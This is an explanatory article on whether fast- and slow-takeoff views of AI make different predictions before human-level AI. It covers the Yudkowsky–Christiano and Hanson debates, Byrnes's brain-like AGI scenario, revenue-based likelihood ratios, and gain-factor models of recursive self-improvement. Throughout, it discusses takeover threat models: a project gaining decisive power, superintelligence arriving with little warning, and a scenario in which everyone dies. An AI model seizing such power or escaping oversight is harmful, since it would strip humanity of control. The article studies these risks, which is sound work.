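# Whether fast and slow takeoff views make different predictions before human-level AI

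## The two views and what would count as a test between them

*Takeoff* is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) with modest effects on the world to AI that transforms it. People have argued for two views of this transition for almost two decades. Proponents of slow takeoff expect weaker AI to have transformed the economy before the most powerful AI arrives. Proponents of fast takeoff expect AI's effects to stay comparatively small until shortly before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Most people on both sides expect the final stretch to be very quick by ordinary standards, so they disagree about the years before it.

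Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a long blog post on the dispute, explains why it matters in practice. In a slow takeoff, the danger becomes obvious before it becomes extreme. Researchers can test AIs slightly below human level and governments have time to act, but so many companies and states are involved that nobody has much control over the outcome. In a fast takeoff, there is little warning, so safety work has to be ready beforehand without any trial and error, and whoever builds the AI first may decide what follows. Anyone choosing between these preparations would like to know early which kind of takeoff to expect, but both views may lead to the same forecasts for the early years, in which case nothing observed in those years could distinguish them.

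### From Good to Christiano

The idea of a runaway process goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 article, quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument doesn't specify how fast this would happen, and it implies little about the world just before the first such machine.

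In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued over both points in dozens of posts on the blog they shared, including Yudkowsky's *The Mechanics of Disagreement*. According to Kaj Sotala's later summary, both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, which Hanson put below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

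Hanson thought the scenario required an absurd amount of growth, some twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about a week. He argued that economic growth has dozens of causes that speed up or slow down one another, and that together they usually produce steady exponential growth. He counted only three sudden and lasting jumps in the growth rate over the last few million years, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky answered that his argument did not depend on the growth happening in a week. He imagined that some years of work would bring an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve explosively. His argument would hold even if this "FOOM", as he called it, took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky countered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult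 but not unheard of. By this point they were arguing less about how long the FOOM would take than about how much everyone else would notice while it was happening.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence, meaning a machine radically beyond human ability. This definition excludes everything that happens before human level. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He modeled the rate of improvement as the effort applied to making the system smarter divided by the difficulty of making it smarter. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely because effort would increase once the AI supplied most of it, while difficulty might well hold steady or fall.

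"Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, made those earlier years the main subject. Christiano thought an intelligence explosion very likely. He wrote that he and the people he disagreed with could tell much the same story about a world with superintelligent AI, but disagreed about the world just before it. He expected that things would already be going crazy when incredibly powerful AI arrived. He called this slow takeoff, although he had in mind a gap of years between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI, which would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Most later writers have followed Christiano's usage.

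### What each side expects

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. If this is true, and also true of the AI slightly worse than that one, then large effects arrive in stages, and economic growth passes through 30% a year on its way from 3% to some enormous figure. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. An Astral Codex Ten post on takeoff models illustrates this with an early coding assistant, such as OpenAI's Codex, that might do 1% of the work of creating the next AI. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and an AI that can do anything humans do would by definition do all of it. Christiano was not certain of any of this and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

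Yudkowsky accepts the first step and rejects the second. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which he comments on the essay passage by passage, he grants that there will always be some precursor but argues that one with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. His example is chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. He adds that obstacles outside the technology can limit a capable system's effects. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. So he expects world output to stay on its usual track until an AI crosses the threshold at which such obstacles stop mattering. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year and then everyone dies, with no period of spectacular growth in between. Someone can hold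 the fast-takeoff view, expecting small effects until late, and still expect a good outcome afterwards.

The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* sorts thinkers by their answers to four questions. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Christiano expects significant changes to the world before AI reaches a critical threshold. Yudkowsky also expects one project to jump suddenly ahead of the others and gain decisive power as a result, while Christiano expects neither. Other combinations are possible. The page lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as agreeing with Christiano that there will be large early changes and no sudden jump, but still expecting one project to gain decisive power.

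### Calendar speed, smoothness and early impact

The words "slow" and "fast" suggest a single scale, and people have used them for at least three different things.

Takeoff speed can mean calendar time, either the time until powerful AI arrives or the time that the last stretch takes. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon describes having long misread "slow takeoff" as a takeoff that takes more years. The mistake was easy to make because Christiano expected both a smoother rise and a later arrival. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be quicker on average. There is good reason to think so, since a smooth takeoff includes useful early AI that helps build its successors.

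Another is the smoothness of the curve. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI of roughly human breadth.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. If a measure had been rising by 2 points a year and one new system added 20 at once, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. The definition needs a stated measure because the same system can be a discontinuity on one measure and ordinary progress on another.

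The third is how much AI changes the world before it reaches human level, which is where the two views differ as Christiano framed them. Steady improvement does not guarantee early impact. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes all of society. The rate of improvement is the same throughout, but anyone who watched only the effects would call the change sudden.

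The claim that a slow takeoff means more AI, sooner, makes sense when it is about early impact. If AI's effect on the world is plotted over time for both views, with superintelligence arriving on the same date, the fast line stays near the bottom and then shoots up. The slow line starts climbing years earlier, so it lies above the fast one until that date, as Astral Codex Ten remarks. This depends on the shared end date, which Yudkowsky disputes. He says that when superintelligence becomes reachable depends on what one believes about how AI improves, and that people with slow-takeoff views have usually expected large effects later, counted from today, than he does. His objection is fair for calendar dates, so "sooner" has to mean earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence. A boom in 2026 is not evidence for the slow-takeoff view just because it came early.

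### Where "before human-level AI" ends

*Human-level AI* here means AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as human experts. *Full automation of AI research* is the point at which an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. A company could reach this point while AI still lagged behind experts in other kinds of cognitive work. Full automation matters because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves the AI that makes the next improvements. This process can begin long before full automation, with humans doing most of the work, but after full automation it can continue without them.

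AI progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better methods. *Effective compute*, which combines the two, is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company that doubles its training computation and finds methods that need half as much computation for the same result has quadrupled its effective compute.

By these definitions, the world in December 2026 is still in the earlier period, though perhaps near its end. AI can already do some things that no human had managed. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". But human-level AI must be able to do virtually all cognitive work, and current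 models still fail at much ordinary expert work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported the same month, in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. AI research is not yet fully automated either. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. If that is right, little time remains for early evidence to be useful.

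### A criterion and a way of weighing evidence

Christiano made a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected it to double over eight years before it doubles within two. World output has lately taken about 25 years to double, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. If output doubled between 2031 and 2035 and then doubled again during 2036, Christiano would be right. If it grew by 5% a year up to 2035 and then doubled during 2036, he would be wrong, because four years of 5% growth add only about 22%. Yudkowsky is willing to take the other side, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as a doubling of output.

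This *four-year doubling criterion* has drawn objections, and it cannot distinguish the two views until growth is much faster than any on record. Earlier evidence has to be weighed another way, usually by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is on one view than on the other.

Someone who thinks the two views equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1. If an event has a 60% chance on the slow-takeoff view and a 30% chance on the fast-takeoff view, seeing it happen moves the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of slow takeoff, a probability of about 67%. The chances of it not happening are 40% and 70%, so if it doesn't happen, the odds move to 4 to 7 and the probability of slow takeoff falls to about 36%. An event with a 90% chance on both views leaves the odds unchanged when it happens. It may surprise other people, and it may be strong evidence that AI will transform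 the world at all, but it isn't evidence about which kind of takeoff is coming.

The arithmetic is easy, but good inputs are hard to get. The percentages are most informative when people write them down in advance, because almost any event can look probable afterwards to someone who wants it to. Ratios from several observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent. Two independent 2-to-1 results make 4 to 1, but a surge in AI investment and a surge in AI chip sales are largely the same event. A test also requires events to which the two sides give different percentages. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for some in 2021 and found it harder than either had expected.

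## The argument that both views expect the same things until late

Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. He suggested scores on AI benchmarks one, two and five years ahead, total investment in AI research, the market value of AI and chip companies, and the spread of products such as translation software and self-driving cars. Yudkowsky's answer helps explain why few bets followed. He described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that continues until it ends the world smoothly. Both know that good forecasters usually extend a straight line on a graph. If they extend the same lines, they will make much the same forecasts for the next few years, and nobody will learn anything about takeoff when those forecasts prove correct.

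### Everyday forecasts as a test

Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky probably did disagree about the near term. Yudkowsky had often said that reality keeps surprising gradualists. His examples included AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If jumps keep surprising gradualists, someone who expects jumps should beat them at everyday forecasting. Christiano expected to win such a contest, because he thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often measurable trends break. But he allowed that they might turn out to agree about the next five years. In that case, he said, Yudkowsky shouldn't point out five years later how closely the world matched his description. Christiano is right about this, because an event that both men thought equally likely doesn't favour either view, even if it resembles one man's story.

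Small differences in prediction would be enough to test the two views if there were several of them. Suppose Yudkowsky and Christiano find five independent events, and Yudkowsky gives each a 20% chance while Christiano gives each 5%. If none of the five happens, the odds move toward Christiano by a factor of (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4. If exactly one happens, they move toward Yudkowsky by a factor of about 2.

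Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a disagreement they could test. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow closer to twofold than tenfold annually. Yudkowsky replied that his model allows large jumps in use, but that he was much less sure whether anyone could charge much for it. He gave no figure to score against Christiano's. They did find one testable disagreement, about how soon an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

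Yudkowsky was reluctant to make near-term forecasts because, as one defender summarized his position, a journey is much harder to predict than its destination. He also complained that gradualists can always find a smooth measure afterwards, even when the abilities people care about arrived abruptly, and that someone will be able to find one even for the end of the world. Christiano responded by offering to name his measures in advance. He thought the exchange had exposed an asymmetry. His expectations about takeoff come from beliefs that also produce forecasts for next year, so next year's events could show him wrong. They could not test Yudkowsky's expectations if those have no bearing on any near-term question on which the two differ. In 2023 Christiano tried to work out how much this should count against the fast-takeoff view.

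### The revenue argument

Christiano's measure was the economic impact of AI before it becomes powerful enough to double world output every year. On the slow-takeoff view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year by then, so automating the whole economy will look like a continuation of the earlier trend. On the fast-takeoff view they will earn less, but its proponents had not said how much less, so Christiano supplied a range. The bottom was $10 million a year, for a world in which about ten people in a basement build the decisive AI. The top was $10 trillion, just short of what he expected himself. He then spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each of the six tenfold increases in the range gets one sixth.

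Suppose AI revenue has risen to some level and takeoff hasn't happened. Let *f* be the fraction of the six steps below that level. On the fast-takeoff view, the probability that takeoff would already have happened was *f*, so the probability that it wouldn't have was 1 − *f*. On the slow-takeoff view, it was practically certain that takeoff wouldn't have happened yet. The likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff is therefore 1/(1 − *f*).

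Christiano estimated that large, general deep learning systems would bring in about $1 billion in 2023. (Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, trains neural networks with many layers.) The $1 billion estimate is two steps out of six, so *f* is one third and the ratio is 1.5.

| AI revenue per year, no takeoff yet | Share of the range passed | Ratio in favour of slow takeoff | Probability of slow takeoff, starting from 50% |
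|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 86% |

The ratios in the table are cumulative. The rise from $10 million to $10 billion doubles the odds, and the two further steps to $1 trillion triple them. So even on Christiano's assumptions, much of the evidence arrives late. In 2023 he thought existing technology could reach $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue without further progress, and revenue has since grown well past the 2023 figure.

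The ratios depend on the range. Christiano was willing to raise the top to $100 trillion, which makes seven steps instead of six. The ratio at $100 billion then falls from 3 to about 2.3, and the one at $1 trillion from 6 to 3.5. Revenue is also an awkward measure. If a company buys its AI supplier, sales between the two become internal transfers and recorded revenue falls, even though the AI is doing the same work. Christiano suggested that spending on AI might be a more reliable measure, especially if large technology companies put most of what their AI produces back into their own business.

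Another participant in the 2023 discussion restated the argument more bluntly, saying that Yudkowsky thought AGI might have arrived by now, Christiano didn't, and it hasn't. He added that the same evidence favours people who think AGI is impossible, which is right, since the ratio compares only two views and a third can gain just as much. Christiano accepted the restatement provided that "by now" refers to a level of impact. It can't refer to a date, because he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2023 at about 5% in 2010 and 2% in 2018, and he wasn't sure that Yudkowsky's dates were any earlier.

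### Why the evidence runs in one direction

In this argument, rising revenue can only count against the fast-takeoff view, so readers may suspect a trick. Christiano granted that no comparable evidence could support fast takeoff before it happens, and he gave a simple case to show why. Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, while Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between time 0 and time 1. If the world still exists at time 0.5, the odds have moved toward Alice by a factor of 2, because she was sure it would survive that long and Bob gave it a 50% chance. By time 0.9 the factor is 10. Bob loses a little credibility every moment the world survives, and he can't gain any until it ends.

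Bob is treated fairly because a rare large gain balances his frequent small losses. Suppose someone starts at 50% on each kind of takeoff and uses Christiano's range. There is a one-in-six chance (half of one third) that takeoff comes before revenue reaches $1 billion, which would raise their probability of fast takeoff to 100%. In the other five cases out of six, it drops to 40%. The average is still 50%, as consistent reasoning requires, because anyone who expects to change their mind in a known direction should do so now. The losses are fair even though, in Yudkowsky's main scenario, nobody would live to record the gain.

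The case does require that Bob really has a spread of dates. Steven Byrnes disputed whether people with the fast-takeoff view have a comparable spread of revenues.

### Byrnes and the half-life of tritium

Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who works on AI that would learn the way the human brain does. He expects a fast takeoff, by which he means less than two years between widespread knowledge of how AGI algorithms work and explosive change. He doesn't regard large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, as early AGI, and he thinks early AGI didn't exist in 2023. So Christiano's question about how much money LLMs would make was about software that Byrnes's theory of takeoff doesn't cover.

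Byrnes compared this to asking what the law of conservation of energy implies about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law implies nothing about the half-life. It would be a mistake to treat that as a forecast spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to trust the law less when the half-life turned out to be about 12 years. A physicist who believes the law can still forecast the half-life well, but only by using other knowledge of nuclear physics. Similarly, Byrnes would forecast LLM revenue from what the systems can do now, what he expects them to do later and how big the markets are. He objected to having Christiano's even spread attributed to him, because he had never held it.

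Christiano replied that the comparison with conservation of energy, which puts no limit on the half-life of tritium, fails once someone makes a claim about takeoff speed. If systems that aren't AGI transform the world before AGI arrives, the takeoff was slow, whatever happens afterwards. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect some limit on what those systems do before AGI, perhaps $10 trillion a year in revenue. Christiano conceded that this limit might produce no evidence for a long time. If all of someone's doubt lay between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, their beliefs would shift only as revenue passed through that range.

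Byrnes accepted that he expected a limit. He said systems short of AGI might come to matter about as much as the internet, the car or the printing press, and then level off. That would be enormous by everyday standards but would not much change how people should prepare for AGI. Christiano asked where exactly their impact would level off, and what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion.

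Byrnes's best point was about the bottom of the range. He argued that nobody sensible would have predicted that AI short of AGI would stay below $1 billion forever, since the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and tourists were already using a bad automatic translator in the 1990s. If everyone expected AI to reach the first billion, reaching it doesn't help distinguish the two views. With a range from $1 billion to $10 trillion, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1 at $1 billion, and from 3 to 2 at $100 billion. Byrnes admitted that he was guessing what had been obvious to people in the past and hadn't checked what they had written. Christiano answered that it had not been obvious, at least to him, that a network trained to imitate human text would be able to handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers.

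Byrnes partly agreed. He said that anyone who hadn't expected LLMs to do what they do, himself included, had to change their mind to some extent. But he thought people should do so by looking at the abilities themselves, and that once they had, they could learn nothing more from the revenue figure. A billion dollars was tiny compared with an information technology industry worth over a trillion. Christiano valued the figure as a summary of how general the systems had become, since it would keep rising only if they kept becoming useful for more things.

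Another participant defended Yudkowsky by describing how someone might hold such a view without thinking about money. This person would believe that thinking comes in two kinds, a weaker one that never becomes fully general and a stronger one that does, and would look for signs of the stronger kind in an AI's output. If they saw none, they would have no reason to change their mind about the division, even if the weaker kind turned out to be worth more than they had guessed. Christiano found the division too vague and asked which tasks LLMs wouldn't be able to do.

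The same participant wondered why Christiano was so annoyed. Christiano had estimated that growing revenue and investment were evidence against fast takeoff by a factor of about 4, which would lower the confidence of someone 99.9% sure of fast takeoff to 99.6%. To the participant, that person would look exactly like someone who had ignored the evidence. Christiano replied that messy subjects usually yield factors of about two, and that ten of these would take a person from 99.9% to about 50%. He didn't mind people still finding fast takeoff more plausible, but he wanted them to keep count of these factors.

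Christiano's use of the factor of 4 is flawed because the factor came from comparing a world that deep learning will transform with one that it won't. Someone can accept that evidence in full and still expect the transformation to be sudden.

### A fast takeoff from outside current AI

In 2025 Byrnes set out at length his own scenario with the late warning that the 2023 argument was about. He believes that a fairly simple learning method underlies human intelligence, that LLMs don't have it, and that somebody will eventually find it. His evidence that it exists is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he takes to be more or less one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for the whole brain fit into a small genome, and humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. Once an AI of this kind does anything impressive,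 Byrnes thinks that reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, and between zero and two years of calendar time. By his reading, the "AI 2027" scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, needs millions of person-years to cross the same gap. He doesn't rule out a single training run that starts with an AI too weak for anyone to notice and ends with superintelligence.

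Byrnes expects little warning because of how he thinks a brain-like AI would learn. LLMs became useful quickly by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. Programs of that kind needed little more work to go far beyond skilled humans than to match them. Until it reached human level, a brain-like system would do nothing that LLMs didn't already do better, so it would attract little money or attention. Byrnes also guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train it, so there would be no unusual data center for anyone to notice. Just before superintelligence, the world would have better chips and cheaper LLMs, which people would take for granted as they now do mobile phones, but he expects nothing like a four-year doubling of world output.

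Unlike I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, this takeoff doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes thinks self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

Byrnes also doesn't expect a delay while the economy adapts. He responds to the common claim that new technologies take decades to spread by arguing that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in an economy right away, and that AGI could do whatever they do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes this approvingly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and applies it to current systems. He thinks businesses have been slow to get value from AI outside coding because the models lack the necessary abilities, and that blaming slow adoption is an excuse. If Patel is right, revenue is a fairly good gauge of ability, which is how Christiano wanted to use it. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects regulation and bureaucracy to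 limit the effects of systems that are already very capable.

Christiano's 2018 reasoning suggests an objection to the scenario. An AI can run faster than a brain, in more copies and on more hardware, and its builders could use these advantages to make up for a poor algorithm and produce useful systems long before they had a good one. Byrnes replies that a gradual rise would require a problem that takes hundreds of person-years to fix and, in the meantime, leaves the AI impressive but short of superintelligence. He can't think of one. This is a weak argument, because people often fail to foresee what will delay a technology that nobody has built.

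Critics also asked why anyone should expect a new kind of AI soon if LLMs do stall, given that neuroscientists have looked for the brain's method for decades. One reply was that many more people can try now that experiments are cheap. A training run with roughly as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. The person who made this point thought such reasons alone shouldn't raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

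Byrnes still held his position in 2026. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he notes that three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computation an LLM needs for a given result agree closely, with the requirement halving every six to eight months. This record can be read as a long series of small improvements, which is what a slow takeoff would look like from the inside. Byrnes considers that reading somewhat misleading. In July he added that, to the extent that it is correct, it reflects LLMs' dependence on data and computation, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. His March post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* makes the narrower claim that a system can't learn through imitation alone how to keep learning, in the sense of permanently absorbing new ideas and building on them. If engineers retrained an LLM in a loop on newly gathered data,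 the continued learning would come from the loop. The post leaves open whether such a loop could work, so it doesn't establish that systems built around LLMs must level off.

One part of the 2025 scenario has fared badly. Byrnes wrote that imitation naturally limits LLMs to existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how to make them much better than that. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a longstanding bound on how many zeros of the zeta function obey it. The full proof that Alpöge found with Claude, which Understanding AI reported in November 2026, went much further. Byrnes's broader claim, that LLMs will mainly assist capable people and not replace them, still stands. Mathematics suits current training unusually well because a computer can check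 the answers, which it can't do for running a company.

### Which versions can lose early

Yudkowsky's version puts an upper limit on world economic growth and rules out almost nothing below it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano he calls it massively overdetermined that world output won't double over four years before the end. He thinks world output returns to its trend after a disturbance, and that only an AGI able to build its own advanced technology could move it off that trend permanently. The precursors he allows for need not be useful. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor reached a self-sustaining reaction, a reactor that almost had one produced no significant power. A few years of 15% growth would count heavily against his view. AI revenue of $1 trillion a year would not, because that is only about 1% of world output and fits easily within the 5% growth he expects. Nearly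 everything in Christiano's table is compatible with this version.

Older versions of the fast takeoff view claimed more. Yudkowsky used to expect real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry, which puts substantial probability near the bottom of Christiano's range. The boom is evidence against that view, roughly as strong as Christiano calculated. People who held it before the boom can't avoid this by switching to the version with only a ceiling, because the likelihood ratio depends on the probabilities they would have given beforehand.

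Some people expect a fast takeoff because they think AGI will arrive before weaker systems have time to spread through the economy. Christiano called this the most realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems. But people who hold this view have to predict when AGI will arrive, and each year without it is evidence against their view.

Different evidence would count against Byrnes. His view allows LLM revenue to rise to the scale of the internet, but he has said in advance what LLMs won't do. In 2025 he gave the example of writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He would also be wrong about LLMs if they replaced the best human AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project, in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, thinks likely in 2027 barring a deliberate slowdown. His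 wider view could partly survive this, since he says that even if LLMs discover the new kind of AI by themselves, his concern is with what comes after. Still, these predictions are the list of tasks that Christiano had asked for, and they are a better test than a revenue figure to which Byrnes never attached a probability.

So a view that permits every outcome should lose credence only to a rival that gave what happened a higher probability, and only by the ratio of the two probabilities. Byrnes is right that nobody can derive this ratio from a theory that has no implications for the question. It has to come from the person's other beliefs. Someone who shares Christiano's forecasts for LLMs up to $1 trillion, but expects a leveling-off somewhere in the next tenfold increase, loses no credence before $1 trillion. If no leveling-off has occurred by about $3 trillion, the odds against them will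 have doubled. Someone who gives no probabilities can't be scored, and can't claim credit for the years in which the world went on as usual.

Christiano's view is harder to refute early than the revenue argument makes it look, because it is about the order of events. He expects large effects to come before overwhelming power. If AI revenue had stuck at $1 billion for twenty years, he could have concluded that powerful AI was further away than he thought. It would count against him if AI came close to fully automating AI research while the economy had barely changed, because tens of trillions of dollars in annual impact would then have to appear in the time left. Such evidence can favour fast takeoff before the end, which Alice and Bob's case doesn't allow for. Bob can gain nothing along the way because neither of them can tell how near the end is, beyond knowing that it hasn't come. If they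 could, a quiet world close to the end would be a point in his favour. For AI, the nearest thing to a sign of how close the end is would be how much of AI research the systems can already do. Christiano could accept this as a measure of the time remaining, but Byrnes could not, since he expects the decisive AI to come from outside the systems being measured.

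## Threshold models of self-improvement and the quiet period before the threshold

Some feedback processes look unremarkable for a long time and then grow uncontrollably, even though nothing unusual happens when the growth starts. If AI research is such a process, a quiet period is poor evidence about how near a takeoff is. Measuring the feedback itself, as physicists did before they started the first nuclear reactor, would provide better evidence.

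### Fermi's reactor and the gain factor

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago to introduce the idea of a threshold. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, releasing more neutrons that can split more atoms. Yudkowsky's key number is *k*, the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round of splitting. Adding bricks raised *k* because each neutron then had more chances to hit uranium before it escaped.

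In AI self-improvement, the *gain factor* *k* is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. Suppose researchers make an AI 1% better at AI research, and *k* is 0.5. The better AI produces a further improvement of 0.5%, which produces another 0.25%, and so on. When *k* is below 1, the total improvement is the original multiplied by 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*). The total is 2 times the original at *k* = 0.5, 5 times at 0.8 and 10 times at 0.9. The feedback then dies away until someone supplies another improvement from outside. When *k* is above 1, each round is bigger than the last and the growth needs no outside help.

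A given change in *k* has little effect when *k* is far below 1 but a large effect when *k* is close to 1. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the multiplication from 1.11 to 1.25, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the multiplication.

Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and on December 2, 1942 they drew one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then settled. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. With *k* at only 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold rise.

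The reaction grew slowly enough to be stopped because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of the fragments of split atoms. Counting only the immediate neutrons, *k* was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late ones arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or grown a thousandfold every second. Yudkowsky remarks that students in Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had simply added bricks to see what would happen.

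Yudkowsky applies the same distinction to AI. Some improvements can feed back quickly, as when an AI rewrites its own software, while others must wait for a new chip factory. He sketches three possibilities. In a fizzle, *k* stays below 1 because easy discoveries run out and each further gain takes exponentially more computing. In a combustion, *k* is slightly above 1, as it arguably is for the world economy already, and AIs speed up growth gradually enough that people have some chance to react. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In an explosion, the quick feedback alone has a *k* well above 1. Yudkowsky's case for the explosion is that evolution made large gains in human intelligence without exponentially growing effort, and that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, as an AI could.

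He also warns that he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. The reactor shows that a process can be quiet and then run away, but whether AI research will do so depends on its own *k*.

### Measuring the approach

Before the last pull, the pile's output would not have alarmed a bystander, but a few measurements of the multiplication, taken well below the threshold, would have been enough to predict where the threshold was. The level at which the neutrons settle is proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), so its inverse is proportional to 1 − *k*. Plotted against *k*, levels of 2, 5 and 10 rise more and more steeply, while their inverses, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, lie on a straight line that reaches zero at the threshold.

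An equivalent measurement for AI would start with an improvement of known size and measure how much further improvement it produced with the same staff and hardware. Repeating this for each new generation of models would show whether the figure was approaching 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, says this would require knowing how much a better AI raises the productivity of later research, how much of that gain survives testing and training to reach the next model, how long the cycle takes, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how far improvements spread between organizations. He divides the gain that reaches the next model by the rate at which progress gets harder to get what he calls a reproduction number, which works like *k*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has introduced a paper on the same subject by two of its researchers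 and seven other economists, and Burtsev notes that the paper's threshold condition is closely related to his.

According to Burtsev, existing data don't separate these quantities. The pace of progress doesn't measure them either, because a company that hires more people and buys more chips will speed up regardless of its *k*. Even a speedup caused by AI is ambiguous. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's findings that capabilities at Anthropic progressed about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. In the simple sum above, a doubled pace could mean *k* = 0.5, where the pace levels off at double after many rounds, or *k* = 1, where it doubles after one round and keeps rising.

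The measurement could mislead near the threshold because gains take many rounds to accumulate. At *k* = 0.9, half of the eventual tenfold gain arrives only after about six further rounds, or three years if each round takes six months. After ten rounds, counting the original improvement as the first, the improvement is multiplied by 6.5 at *k* = 0.9 and by 16 at *k* = 1.1. After fifty rounds, the multipliers are 10 and about 1,160. So a process just above the threshold may be hard to tell from one just below it for some time.

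The quiet period can last well beyond the threshold. In the most extreme of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number starts at 3.75, yet AI takes another 4.5 years to reach AGI because research starts at a slow pace. Superintelligence follows less than half a year later. Burtsev chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts, but the simulation shows that a lack of visible acceleration doesn't prove that *k* is below 1.

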